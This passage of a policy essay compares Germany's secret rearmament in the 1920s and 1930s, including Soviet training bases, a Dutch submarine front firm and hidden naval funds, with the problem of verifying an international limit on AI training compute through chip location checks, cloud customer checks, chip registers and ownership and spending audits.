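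Most of the ventures failed. The civil war had left the country poor and its transport in chaos. The Junkers works became one of the most productive aircraft factories in the Soviet Union but disappointed both sides. Airpages' *Aviation of World War II* quotes Felix Dzerzhinsky, the head of the Soviet secret police, wondering in 1925 whether it was an accident that the concession had "done next to nothing for us". His officers collected compromising material on the company's representatives. The owner of Junkers, who had lost a great deal of money, leaked details to members of the German parliament, and the story reached the British press in December 1926.

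By then the two armies were already moving from mass production to a more modest plan of schools and test ranges. The Soviet Union could barely supply the materials, skilled labour and railways that mass production needed, but a school or range needed a few dozen machines, some instructors and a lot of empty land.

### The flying school at Lipetsk

The school at Lipetsk, a spa town about 400 kilometres from Moscow, began with fighters that the German army could not lawfully bring into Germany. The army had ordered 50 Fokker D.XIIIs from the Netherlands during the Ruhr crisis of 1923, but the crisis ended before they arrived. In April 1925 the German and Soviet sides signed an agreement that gave the Germans part of a Soviet military airfield. Only a tenth of the field was level and the hangars were tents, so the Germans built hangars, workshops, housing and an engine laboratory.

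Students started in the summer of 1926. Each year 10 to 20 fighter pilots, who had already learned to fly in Germany, spent May to September on formation flying, gunnery and mock combat. From 1928 the school also ran six-month courses for observers, who navigated, took photographs and directed artillery by radio. German reconnaissance crews then flew in the Red Army's autumn manoeuvres, working with Soviet commanders through an interpreter, and so got practice that no civil flying club in Germany could have given them.

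About 120 fighter pilots and 100 observers completed the training at Lipetsk. According to War on the Rocks, nearly 1,000 Germans lived there over the years, so most must have been instructors, mechanics, engineers and other staff.

Many of the engineers came to test bombs, bomb releases, machine guns and new aircraft from makers such as Heinkel, Junkers, Albatros, Arado and Dornier. Johnson writes in his later paper that six of Germany's seven aircraft manufacturers signed contracts to develop prototypes for the base, but in his War on the Rocks article that all seven sent aircraft. Either way, almost every German aircraft maker knew about the base. Its graduates filled many of the senior posts in the Luftwaffe, the air force that Hitler unveiled in 1935.

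### Tanks at Kama, gas at Podosinki and Tomka

The tank school, known as Kama, was near Kazan, about 800 kilometres east of Moscow. More than 200 German and Soviet students took summer courses there in driving, commanding and maintaining armoured vehicles. Krupp, Rheinmetall, Daimler and M.A.N. sent engineers to work on prototypes. That work led to the Panzers I to IV, which made up most of Germany's tank production in the Second World War.

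The two armies signed a contract for joint gas research in August 1926. Their first site was Podosinki, on the edge of Moscow. The German chemists travelled there as employees of a Society for Agricultural Products and spent that autumn testing ways to spray gas from aircraft, with attacks on cities in mind. Some test runs were too inaccurate to continue so close to the capital, so the work moved to a larger, purpose-built site in the Saratov region, code-named Tomka. Fictitious companies signed the agreement under which Tomka operated, according to Wikipedia's *Tomka gas test site*.

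The gas trials persuaded German commanders that chemical weapons would not work alongside the fast, mobile style of war they were planning. This was useful to learn before building factories, because Germany was rearming on a small budget. War on the Rocks argues that Germany saved money by testing a few prototypes in secret, and kept up with foreign military technology at a fraction of what other countries spent.

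### Why the Soviets agreed

The Soviet government wanted German technology, capital and teachers, and it made them part of the terms. The Soviet air force got access to all the equipment at Lipetsk and could train its own men there. By the end of 1926, the school had given further training to 16 Soviet pilots and 45 mechanics. Over the years, 156 senior Soviet officers also went to Germany for courses and manoeuvres.

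The Red Army's head of mechanisation listed what his designers had taken from the German tanks at Kama, including a Krupp suspension, a welded chassis, gunsights and optical instruments. The Germans copied the three-man turret of the Soviet T-28. By 1931, Germans were managing about half of the Soviet chemical weapons production programme. NTI's *Russia Chemical Overview* judges that by the 1930s the programme no longer lagged behind those of other industrial powers.

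Soviet factories made 26 tanks in 1928 and 3,121 in 1932. Stalin's industrialisation drive explains much of the increase, but Johnson finds that by the eve of the war most Soviet tank and chemical weapons production depended on plants that German firms had built, managed or equipped.

The Soviets did not trust the Germans. The local secret police watched the staff at Lipetsk, and when the Soviets thought the Germans were sharing too little, they stole blueprints. The Soviets also had their own reasons to keep the bases secret, since they were working with aristocratic officers who had recently crushed communist risings in Germany. They were unlikely to let foreign inspectors in, because they had much to gain from the bases and something to lose from publicity.

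### What could have exposed the bases

The German army hid both its trainees and its equipment. Serving officers formally left the army before a course at Lipetsk and rejoined afterward. Younger pilots went as civilians before they enlisted, so they had no military record to hide. Students travelled in groups of eight to ten, and the school forbade them to photograph the German equipment. The Germans set up a customs post at the base so that parts did not have to clear customs at the usual crossing points, where someone might be watching. They flew some aircraft out disguised as mail planes.

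A visit to Lipetsk would have confirmed that Germany ran a flying school there, but the Allies had no right to inspect the site and the Soviet government had no reason to invite them. Without a visit, an outsider would have had trouble telling the school from the Soviet squadron on the same airfield.

Shipping records offered a better chance of detection. On 28 June 1925 the Fokkers left the German port of Stettin for Leningrad on the steamer *Edmund Hugo Stinnes IV*, and from there they continued by rail. Allied inspectors were still in Germany, with the right to go anywhere, and fifty fighters are a bulky cargo. An inspector at the docks, or a question to the Dutch factory about its largest customer, might have revealed the whole scheme before the first student arrived. But the inspectors were looking mainly for weapons left over from the war, and nobody had assigned them to watch exports.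 This chance was gone after they left Germany in January 1927, and the bases grew.

Tracking discharged officers would have been slower and less certain. The treaty helped a little by capping the officer corps at 4,000 and requiring long service, so an officer who resigned in spring and returned in autumn should have stood out. But the army planned for only about 30 serving officers on each course, less than one per cent of the corps, and a list compiled once a year could miss a six-month absence. The young civilians would not have appeared on the list. In 1932 the Defence Ministry made its officer lists secret for the first time.

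Discovery alone might not have ended the German-Soviet cooperation. Revelations about it in 1926 brought down the German government, but the Allies did nothing and the cooperation resumed after a short pause.

### Renting computing power abroad

An AI developer could go abroad by renting chips from a foreign cloud company, setting up a subsidiary that buys chips in another country, or working in a data centre that a friendly government provides.

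Renting chips abroad is much easier than running secret bases there, as the German army did. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, takes about 700,000 hours of work by one H100 chip at 40 per cent of full speed. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is about $1.4 million, and the customer can spread the work over as many chips as it likes. The engineers can stay at home, and only data has to cross the border, so inspectors have no ship to search. A finished model with 405 billion parameters stored at two bytes each would be an 810-gigabyte file, which a one-gigabit connection can carry in under two hours.

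Companies already have a reason to use computing power abroad. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but the restrictions covered ownership better than use. As of June 2026 a customer could still rent chips that it was not allowed to buy, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The commentator Craig Crawford writes in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (2026) that Chinese companies do use computing power without taking delivery of a chip. Those that did so within the rules were using a gap in them, and a capability limit that covered only the chips inside each party's borders would leave the same gap open.

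Chip rentals are hard for outsiders to document because they leave little more than a contract and entries in the cloud company's logs. Investigators know more about smuggled chips, which leave customs forms, company filings and sometimes an indictment. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips entered China illegally in 2024 and 2025. The estimate comes from statistical models based on known smuggling schemes, and nobody knows what share of all smuggling those schemes represent. The scale of the diversion was still an open question after the Senate questioned Nvidia's chief executive on 3 December 2026, according to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026).

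The smuggling cases also show how much a third country's records can reveal. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace restricted Nvidia chips through universities and through transshipment in Southeast Asia. It also mapped the ownership of a chip importer with $4.6 billion in business. Roughly the same search could have found the Fokkers at Stettin. According to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which cites Reuters, American officials have also hidden tracking devices in shipments that they considered high-risk. But a tracker only shows where a shipment goes, so it can't detect the use of rented chips, which never move.

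US rules have started to catch up. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to restrict chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and to require licences for five more countries (CyberScoop, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet, names the five as Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and reports that the rule also covers remote access (*Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain*, 2026). If that is right, Washington now controls some uses of a chip abroad as well as its sale. But the rule is still one country's export control, and it limits who may use American chips rather than what anyone may train on them.

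### Checking where a chip is

The Commerce Department's export bureau has few staff to monitor a supply chain that runs through many countries. A chip may pass from its designer to a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user, and any of them can divert it. Researchers and members of Congress therefore want chips to have features that help verify their location.

The most promising method is to time signals between the chip and a trusted server. The server sends a random number for the chip to sign, so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 100 × *t* kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres, so it cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000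 kilometres away. Its operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem closer. Slow networks also delay answers, so a chip that is where its operator says it is may sometimes fail the test and need further checking.

The result is a circle on a map, much less precise than a satellite position. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers this precise enough for export controls and much harder to fake than GPS. It also finds that software alone could verify location at fairly low cost, so manufacturers would not need to design a new chip.

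CSET's researchers compared timed signals with GPS, network mapping, inventory software and inspections in person, by post and by video. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only timed signals and in-person inspections passed. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. The researchers would still keep inspections for follow-up, because someone has to visit when a chip stops responding.

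No law requires any of this yet. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location and to report evidence of diversion or tampering. A House committee approved one version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, and Senate leaders agreed to attach another to the annual defence bill, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). In mid-November, the Senate was still considering it alongside two other chip-security bills.

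Industry groups have lobbied against the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him it could meet them (summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*, 2026). This is thin evidence, because Foster co-sponsors the bill and has nothing in writing from Nvidia. Together with the two technical studies, though, it makes the claim of infeasibility look weak.

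Roll Call quotes a September letter to congressional leaders in which other groups, led by the Information Technology Industry Council, warned that the bill would increase foreign distrust of American technology. That worry is harder to dismiss, because a government that suspects a hidden off-switch or a spying device may buy its chips elsewhere, and those chips would not respond to the server.

Location checks are of limited use against offshore training mainly because they cannot identify who is using a chip. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, objects that a chip in a Singapore server may be used by an American company or by an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks would catch chips smuggled into a forbidden country but would miss any that a forbidden customer had rented in a lawful data centre.

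### Checking who rents it

The company that rents out the chip is in a better position to know. Under a know-your-customer rule, it would check who a new customer was, who owned that customer and who was paying before selling them large amounts of computing. It would keep the records and report suspicious requests, much as banks do.

American policy falls well short of this. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would allow but not require cloud companies to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Its sponsors present it as legal clarity for companies that want to help. A company that preferred not to know about misuse, or not to lose a good customer, would not have to change anything it does.

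A compulsory check would also have trouble detecting false fronts. The pilots at Lipetsk were officially civilians, and the chemists at Podosinki officially worked for an agricultural society. A developer's subsidiary in a third country can have a real address, real local directors and a real bank account. To find out who owns it, a cloud company would have to trace the ownership through a series of registers, and some countries keep theirs closed.

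Usage is harder to disguise than identity, because a cloud company has to meter its customers to bill them and so already knows how many chip-hours each account has bought. An agreement could require it to report any account that passed, say, 100,000 H100-hours in a year, about a seventh of what a run at the 10^24 ceiling needs. The inspectors would then ask what the work was, regardless of who the customer claimed to be. Many reports would concern inference services and ordinary research. A developer could also stay under the threshold by splitting its work among seven or more accounts, so the rule would have to add up the usage of accounts with a common owner.

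Inspectors cannot use metering to tell a forbidden training run from a popular chatbot. To do that, they would need to verify workloads inside the cloud company's data centres. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for rules on thousands of chips running for months, so a modest rented run under a strict ceiling could fall below that scale.

### Binding the host

All of these checks depend on the country where the data centre is. A cloud company there will open its records if the government requires it to, but a government outside the agreement has no duty to require this.

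Part of the remedy is a limit that applies to developers wherever they work. The Versailles ban on German military missions abroad worked this way, so Germany breached it by running the bases even though they were on Soviet soil. An AI agreement could bind each party's companies, subsidiaries and citizens wherever they trained a model, and require them to declare what they rented abroad. Such a rule would give inspectors the right to examine the developer's contracts and payments at home, a right the Control Commission never had for Special Group Russia. It would not cover a foreign company that trained a model for itself and then handed over the file.

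The other part is pressure on the host country. A bill before Congress shows how this might work, although it covers chipmaking machines rather than chips. The United States would first ask allies to match its export controls. If an ally did not, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's equipment makers. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML, which makes some of the most important machines, and China has protested against this and similar measures. Such threats can make a reluctant country cooperate, but they use up goodwill that an inspectorate would later need from the same governments.

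A host could also gain by joining. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could verify how exported chips were used, the United States could replace some country-wide bans with narrower rules and sell more chips abroad. A government that accepted checks on its data centres would then get more chips. The Allies had no comparable offer for Moscow, which wanted military technology that Germany would supply and they would not.

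This approach would work best with countries that depend on imported chips and want to keep buying them. It would work less well with a country that had stockpiled many chips before the agreement began, because its data centres could keep running for years after deliveries stopped. It would hardly work at all with a country that made its own advanced chips. Scher and colleagues would include both the United States and China in their agreement from the start, which removes the two largest potential hosts. If either stayed out, the other's developers could train models there, where no inspector could enter.

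## The submarine design firm in The Hague and the navy's secret funds

While Germany's bases in the Soviet Union depended on a friendly government, the German navy used a private company in a neutral country to keep designing submarines, which the Treaty of Versailles banned outright. Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS), Dutch for "engineering office for shipbuilding", looked like a Dutch firm that designed submarines for foreign navies. Three German shipyards owned most of it. The navy owned the rest through a front company in Berlin and supported the work from secret funds. AI chip smugglers hide behind similar companies.

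### Three shipyards and a Dutch name

The Allies read the treaty's ban on submarines as covering design too. By mid-1919 the navy and the shipyards had closed their submarine design offices and destroyed many of the drawings. That July Ulrich Blum, a former officer of the navy's submarine inspectorate, suggested to Krupp that its Kiel shipyard, Germaniawerft, draw up submarine plans and sell them abroad through middlemen. Krupp declined but kept its designers on, according to Rössler's history of the German design offices, *Die deutschen Uboot-Konstruktionsbüros* (1997).

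Foreign navies were soon buying German submarine expertise. In 1920 Germaniawerft and another yard, Vulcan, sold Japan the plans of two wartime submarines with the German navy's consent, and several designers went to Japan as advisers. The next year Argentina, which hoped to build ten boats to German plans, hired a former German flotilla commander and two naval engineers to help it build up a submarine force. Before the project fell through, the German navy asked Germaniawerft, Vulcan and a third yard, AG Weser, to form a consortium to bid for such work. They did so in July 1922. Blum became commercial director, and Hans Techel, who had run Germaniawerft's submarine design since 1907, became technical director.

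The consortium gave itself a Dutch name and planned to register in the Netherlands, outside the treaty's reach. The Dutch government refused to register a company with German managers, so for three years IvS worked from Kiel. Then a lawyer in The Hague, Blaupot ten Cate, registered the firm in his own name. In the summer of 1925 nine designers and engineers and a secretary moved into an office building in the city, and Techel followed in February 1926.

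The years in Kiel were probably the riskiest for IvS, because Allied inspectors could enter any German shipyard and the Allies read the treaty as banning the work. But a few men at drawing boards were easy to overlook in a large yard, and IvS had not yet built anything.

### Mentor Bilanz

On 1 July 1925 the navy opened a front company in Berlin called Mentor Bilanz, which was officially a consultancy for auditing and financial transactions. Robert Moraht, a retired submarine commander, ran it from an office in the building of the navy's weapons department. Another front company, Tebeg, had rooms at the same address and planned the purchase of war supplies beyond what the treaty allowed.

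Mentor Bilanz passed the navy's money to IvS. The first large payment, one million reichsmarks towards an order for two Turkish submarines, came from a secret fund in the Naval Transport Division. It mattered because IvS had very little capital of its own. In return, Mentor Bilanz became a partner with 28 per cent of the firm, and the three yards held 24 per cent each.

Mentor Bilanz also passed the navy's instructions to IvS, so the navy did not have to write to The Hague directly. The company dealt with the officer in charge of the navy's submarine desk, which the navy disguised as an office for anti-submarine questions.

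### Boats for Turkey, Spain and Finland

IvS designed submarines for real customers, which made it a better cover than a shell company. Several of the boats also served as prototypes for the submarines Germany built after 1934.

| Boats | Built in | Buyer | Use to the German navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two boats, 1927 | Rotterdam | Turkey | First large order, based on a wartime German type |
| E 1, 1930 | Cádiz | Intended for Spain, sold to Turkey in 1935 | Forerunner of the Type I |
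| Three *Vetehinen*-class boats | Turku | Finland | Prototypes for the Type VII |
| CV 707, later *Vesikko* | Turku | Finland | Prototype of the Type II |

The Spanish boat came out of German war planning. Early in 1926 the navy's leaders considered which submarines to build first if war came, and in May they chose three types from 1917 and 1918. Hardly any drawings of one type, the UG, survived, so they asked IvS to design it anew and looked for a friendly country to test it in. Captain Walter Lohmann, who controlled the secret fund, and Captain Wilhelm Canaris, later the head of German military intelligence, arranged for a yard in Cádiz to build the boat. Their partner, the Spanish industrialist Horacio Echevarrieta, proved expensive to work with, and the design changed several times as it grew by about 100 cubic metres.

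German engineers used the boat to test new equipment, including torpedo tubes that suppressed the large air bubble that usually gave away a submarine when it fired. Spain later lost interest in buying it. The Soviet navy, which Germany would later fight, developed a class of submarines from a modified version of the design Germany had secretly paid for.

The contracts in Finland let IvS help choose and train the crews, and let its staff, many of them former German naval officers, join the sea trials. Germany thus gained practice in handling modern submarines while it officially had none.

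When the navy began preparing to build submarines at home in 1934, it already had tested designs. The first 24 boats, U 1 to U 24, were Type IIs, developed from CV 707. The next two, U 25 and U 26, were Type Is, developed from the Spanish boat. The Type VII drew on the UG design and the larger Finnish boats. Germany eventually built about 700 Type VIIs, more than any other type of submarine.

By then the firm's cover had failed. The New York Times reported the firm's close links with the German navy, and the story hurt its business. On 12 December 1934 the navy decided to give up its share in the firm, effective 16 March 1935. The navy lost little, because most of the design work had already moved to Germany or was about to.

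### Captain Lohmann's money

Lohmann was a logistics officer whose father had been a director of a large shipping line. He took charge of the navy's "black" funds early in 1923. *The Lohmann Affair*, a declassified CIA article based on captured German documents, puts their sources at:

- at least $25 million from the sale of warships and submarines that the Allies had ordered Germany to scrap
- about $2.5 million from money that the German parliament voted during the Ruhr crisis
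- about $2.25 million from elsewhere.

In March 1925 Lohmann bought control of a private bank, the Berliner Bankverein, and sent most of the money through it. A single auditor, chosen by Lohmann, checked the accounts and could query the bookkeeping but not the purpose of a payment. Besides IvS, the fund supported aircraft makers, a flying service that trained naval officers, and secret work on motor torpedo boats. Lohmann started some of the projects without telling even the commander of the navy.

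By about 1926 the fund was running low, and Lohmann tried to refill it through business. One of his companies planned to raise sunken ships by surrounding them with ice. Another tried to make motor fuel from potatoes. The Berliner Bacon Company, which was bankrupt by mid-1927, was meant to take the British bacon market from the Danes, using fast refrigerated ships that could carry troops in wartime.

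Lohmann's worst investment was Phoebus, Germany's third-largest film producer. He wanted it to make patriotic films and hoped to use its foreign offices as cover for spies. Phoebus had capital of about $1 million. Lohmann put in more than $2.5 million through five grants and told his superiors about only one of them. In 1927 he personally signed two loan guarantees in the name of the German state.

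A former Phoebus director told the story to Kurd Wenkel, a financial journalist at the *Berliner Tageblatt*, who checked it and published it on 8 and 9 August 1927. Wenkel thought he had found a navy scheme to help the political right and seems not to have known about the rearmament work. But he reported Lohmann's connection with the Berliner Bankverein. An investigator with access to the bank's payments could have traced them to Mentor Bilanz, the aircraft firms and the boat in Spain.

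The government pressed the newspaper to drop the subject and asked party leaders to keep quiet. Before parliament debated the matter, it announced that the defence minister and the head of the navy would resign. One Communist deputy, Ernst Schneller, correctly said that Lohmann had been involved in building submarines in Spain. But he also claimed that the Allies were helping Germany prepare an attack on the Soviet Union, and the mainstream press ignored him. Lohmann retired on a reduced pension because a court-martial would have attracted publicity.

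After the scandal the cabinet created a commission to approve all secret military projects. The heads of the army and navy sat on it with the finance minister and the president of the national audit office. The navy got a secret "B" budget under an ordinary budget officer, who could not start projects of his own. The budget rose from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933. *The Lohmann Affair* describes this as a much larger operation than Lohmann's, but that seems inconsistent with its own figures, since $30 million over his five years would average about $6 million a year. Perhaps much of the scrap money was gone before he took over.

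The new controls made the secret programme harder to discover. Waste had exposed Lohmann because it left angry business partners and unpaid loans, and professional auditors now prevented it. The navy also closed Mentor Bilanz in April 1928, although the press had not found it. Its successor, Igewit, opened that autumn in an office building shared with a property company, a lawyer and an agent for adding machines.

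### Budgets that hid the spending

Lohmann's fund lay outside the state budget, but the army hid its money within it. Each year the Defence Ministry and the chancellor's office inflated the estimates for items such as parts and labour, parliament approved the totals, and officials moved the surplus to secret projects, including the flying school at Lipetsk. A separate secret budget, known as the "blue" budget and administered by a special branch of the audit office, provided 10 million reichsmarks for military aviation. After the inspectors left in 1927, this money helped to pay for new airfields in remote parts of the country.

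Under Hitler the gap became much wider. Germany still published a "white" budget, which showed about 340 million reichsmarks for 1936 in the accounts covering the Luftwaffe's growth. The secret "black" budget for that year was more than three billion, about nine times as much. The same government office prepared both budgets, so many officials must have known that the published one was false.

The Mefo bills hid borrowing in a similar way. In 1933 several large industrial firms set up a company called Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft, or Mefo, which had capital of one million reichsmarks and did no metallurgical research. When an arms maker delivered goods, it wrote a bill for Mefo to pay, and Mefo accepted it. The arms maker could sell the bill to a bank for cash, because the state guaranteed it and the central bank had promised to buy it. The bill fell due within months, but the holder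 could renew it for up to five years. The government got its weapons at once, and the debt did not appear in the budget. By 1938 Mefo had accepted about 12 billion reichsmarks of these bills, some 12,000 times its capital.

In March 1935, Hitler announced the Luftwaffe and brought back conscription. From then on, anyone could tell that Germany was rearming without seeing its secret accounts, and the false figures mainly hid how fast it was rearming.

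In January 1919 Marshal Foch proposed controls on German spending, but the Allies left them out of the treaty. According to Tanner, the proposal covered industrial investment as well as the military budget. A limit on the published budget alone would have achieved little, because Germany falsified the budget and Lohmann's money was never in it. To enforce a spending limit, the inspectors would have needed to see the accounts of ministries, banks and arms makers.

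### Front companies that buy AI chips

The people behind today's front companies have a simpler aim than the German navy had. They want to buy American AI chips and get them to China despite US export controls. No AI treaty prohibits this, and the buyers may be companies rather than governments. But a state that wanted to keep chips off a treaty register could buy them in the same way.

The largest case became public in March 2026. Prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to send American-made servers to China using a pass-through company that posed as the customer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the men also forged documents and set up dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Choudhury (2026), in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*, put the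 value at $2.5 billion or more and linked the men to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, which suspended them. Chang was still a fugitive when the charges became public.

In October 2026 the FBI's investigation of another supplier led to the arrest of Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes a three-count indictment over servers that he allegedly shipped to China through third countries with false paperwork.

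*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, a trade-press summary (Faisal, 2026), covers cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026. Prosecutors charged eleven people, two of whom have pleaded guilty. The alleged method was similar in each case. A front company bought the hardware from an American supplier, the paperwork named a buyer that never received it, and a broker in Southeast Asia redirected the shipment to China. In the oldest case, the front was a Tampa company named Janford Realtor, which sounded like a real estate business.

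The four cases cannot include the Super Micro one, which is more than twice as large as all of them together. Adding it brings the total to about $3.5 billion. At roughly $31,000 per H100, the price used in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, that would buy about 110,000 chips. This is about a quarter of the 450,000 or more chips that smugglers took into China in 2024 and 2025, according to the estimate described earlier. The real share is probably smaller, because the dollar figures cover whole servers and some of the chips were newer, more expensive models. If the estimate is anywhere near right, most smuggling has not led to a prosecution.

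Some of the traffic may go through real buyers. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies based in the United States. Some had bought advanced chips and then leased or sold them to other companies in Southeast Asia. A seller who checked only the customer's address would have seen an ordinary American firm.

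### What Nvidia told the Senate

Nvidia designs most of the chips in these cases, and for years it denied that smugglers were getting them into China. On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he did, "regretfully", believe that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public admission.

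Huang said the problem arises further down the supply chain, after Nvidia has sold its chips to server makers. When a senator asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang replied that their users were "not my customers" and called identifying end users "a real problem for the world". The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, listed smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access as ways around the controls. He told Nvidia to preserve all its records on the matter (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

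After the hearing, Nvidia said Huang had made clear that it complies with export control laws. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Both statements can be true even though chips were smuggled, because the law mostly concerns what a seller knew about its customer. Huang testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China.

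His account of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, shows how little a seller can find out by asking. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Nvidia later found Megaspeed reluctant to have some of its data-centre chips examined. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025 and was still learning from press reports about affiliates Megaspeed may have worked with. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia could stop further sales, but it had no right to inspect the chips it had already sold. Under an agreement that gave inspectors that right, Megaspeed's reluctance would have been enough to start an inquiry.

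Huang also told the committee about Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia tool that helps verify the identity and location of chips beyond the company's immediate customers. He added that some customers and countries might not accept it. The buyers with the most to hide will not use a voluntary tool, which is a good reason to make such checks a condition of sale.

### Registers and chain of custody

A chip register would close much of the gap in tracking between a chip's first sale and its final user. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory onward. They add that this is easier if export controls keep most chips in a few countries, because fewer governments then have to cooperate.

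For new chips, the record would begin at the factory, where the manufacturer would enter each chip's serial number and the name of the first buyer. The server maker would confirm it had received the chip and record which server it went into. Both the seller and the buyer would need to record every later sale. The last registered holder would have to explain a missing chip, so a reseller would have a strong reason to find out who its customer was.

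Supplier records provide an independent check. If a factory's books show a million chips shipped and the server makers' books show 990,000 received, somebody has to account for the other 10,000, some of which will be spares or rejects. To hide a diversion, a smuggler would have to falsify the books of several companies in different countries so that they still agreed.

Inspectors would also need to confirm that the hardware matched the register. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions relabelled goods and an inspection involving 2,107 servers. An inspector who only counts boxes or reads their labels can mistake dummies for real hardware, much as Allied inspectors could have accepted the airframes that Fokker left behind. A better test is to have each chip sign a random number, as in location checks, because a dummy has no key to sign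 with. A dummy could pass the request to the real chip in another country, but the delay in the answer would reveal this.

The inspectors could test a random sample of chips rather than every one. If one per cent of the chips at a large site were fakes, a sample of 300 would include at least one fake about 95 per cent of the time. The inspectors would have to pick the sample themselves on the day, so that the operator could not prepare those racks in advance.

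None of this would have revealed much about IvS, which mainly produced drawings. A register of submarines would have listed its boats as the lawful property of Turkey and Finland. Supplier records might have helped a little. The treaty barred Germany from exporting arms, so a German-made torpedo tube in the yard at Cádiz would have been evidence that its maker had violated the treaty. Questions about who owned IvS would have been more awkward for the firm.

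### Finding the real owner

To check who owns a company, an inspector starts with the shareholder named on the company register and finds out on whose behalf that person holds the shares. The inspector does the same for each company in the chain until reaching a person or a government. For IvS this would have taken three steps. The Dutch register named Blaupot ten Cate, he held the shares for the three German yards and Mentor Bilanz, and Mentor Bilanz acted for the navy.

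Dutch officials knew something of the firm's German ties, since they had refused to register it while Germans openly ran it. But the Netherlands had been neutral in the war and had no duty to enforce the Treaty of Versailles. The Allied inspectors did have that duty, and until the end of January 1927 they could have visited the Berlin office of Mentor Bilanz. They would have found an auditing firm run by a submarine commander, occupying part of a naval building and holding a large share in a submarine designer. But they would have needed a tip from The Hague to know to look there. An AI agreement could require company registrars to pass such information to inspectors, and could bind countries that host the companies as well as those that train models.

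Many countries now ask companies to report anyone who holds more than 25 per cent of their shares. Under such a rule, IvS would have had to report Mentor Bilanz, which held 28 per cent, but none of the yards, which held 24 per cent each. The navy could have avoided even that report by cutting Mentor Bilanz's stake to 25 per cent. For companies that buy large numbers of AI chips, a lower threshold would be safer, and the rule should count shareholders who act together as one owner. Inspectors should also ask who lends the company money and who chooses its managers. The million reichsmarks from the navy's fund was a better sign of who backed IvS than the share register.

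A similar weakness could affect the new American licensing rule for five countries. EconoTimes reports that the rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States. If the exemption depends on a company's headquarters address rather than its ultimate owner, companies like those in the CBS investigation could use it.

A much simpler test would catch some fronts. A property firm in Tampa has no obvious need for servers that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, and a supplier can ask in a few minutes where the buyer will install them and who will supply the electricity. These questions would stop careless smugglers, but a government with time to prepare would give its front a real data centre and some real customers, just as the German navy's front, IvS, had a real customer in Turkey, for which it built submarines.

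### Following the money

A spending audit would have been the surest way to expose the navy's part in IvS, if the auditors had worked for the Allies. German auditors knew about the secret budgets and helped to run them. Foreign auditors with access to the Berliner Bankverein could have traced the payments from the Naval Transport Division to the front companies, and would have found the aircraft projects in the same ledgers.

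The inspectors could also have started with the source of the money. Most of Lohmann's funds came from ships that Germany had scrapped on Allied orders, so the Allies knew which ships they were and could have estimated what the metal and machinery would fetch. At least $25 million had come in, and the inspectors could have asked the navy to account for it. An AI agreement that made a party close data centres would create similar income from the sale of buildings, cooling plant and power equipment. Inspectors should track that income as well as the chips.

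Auditing the buyer would work best against large AI projects. At the price used above, 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion, not counting the building and the power supply. A government might conceal that much, as Germany did in 1936, but it would need many officials and several false accounts. The ten small clusters that could exceed the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues would cost only about $5 million, too little to stand out in a large defence budget.

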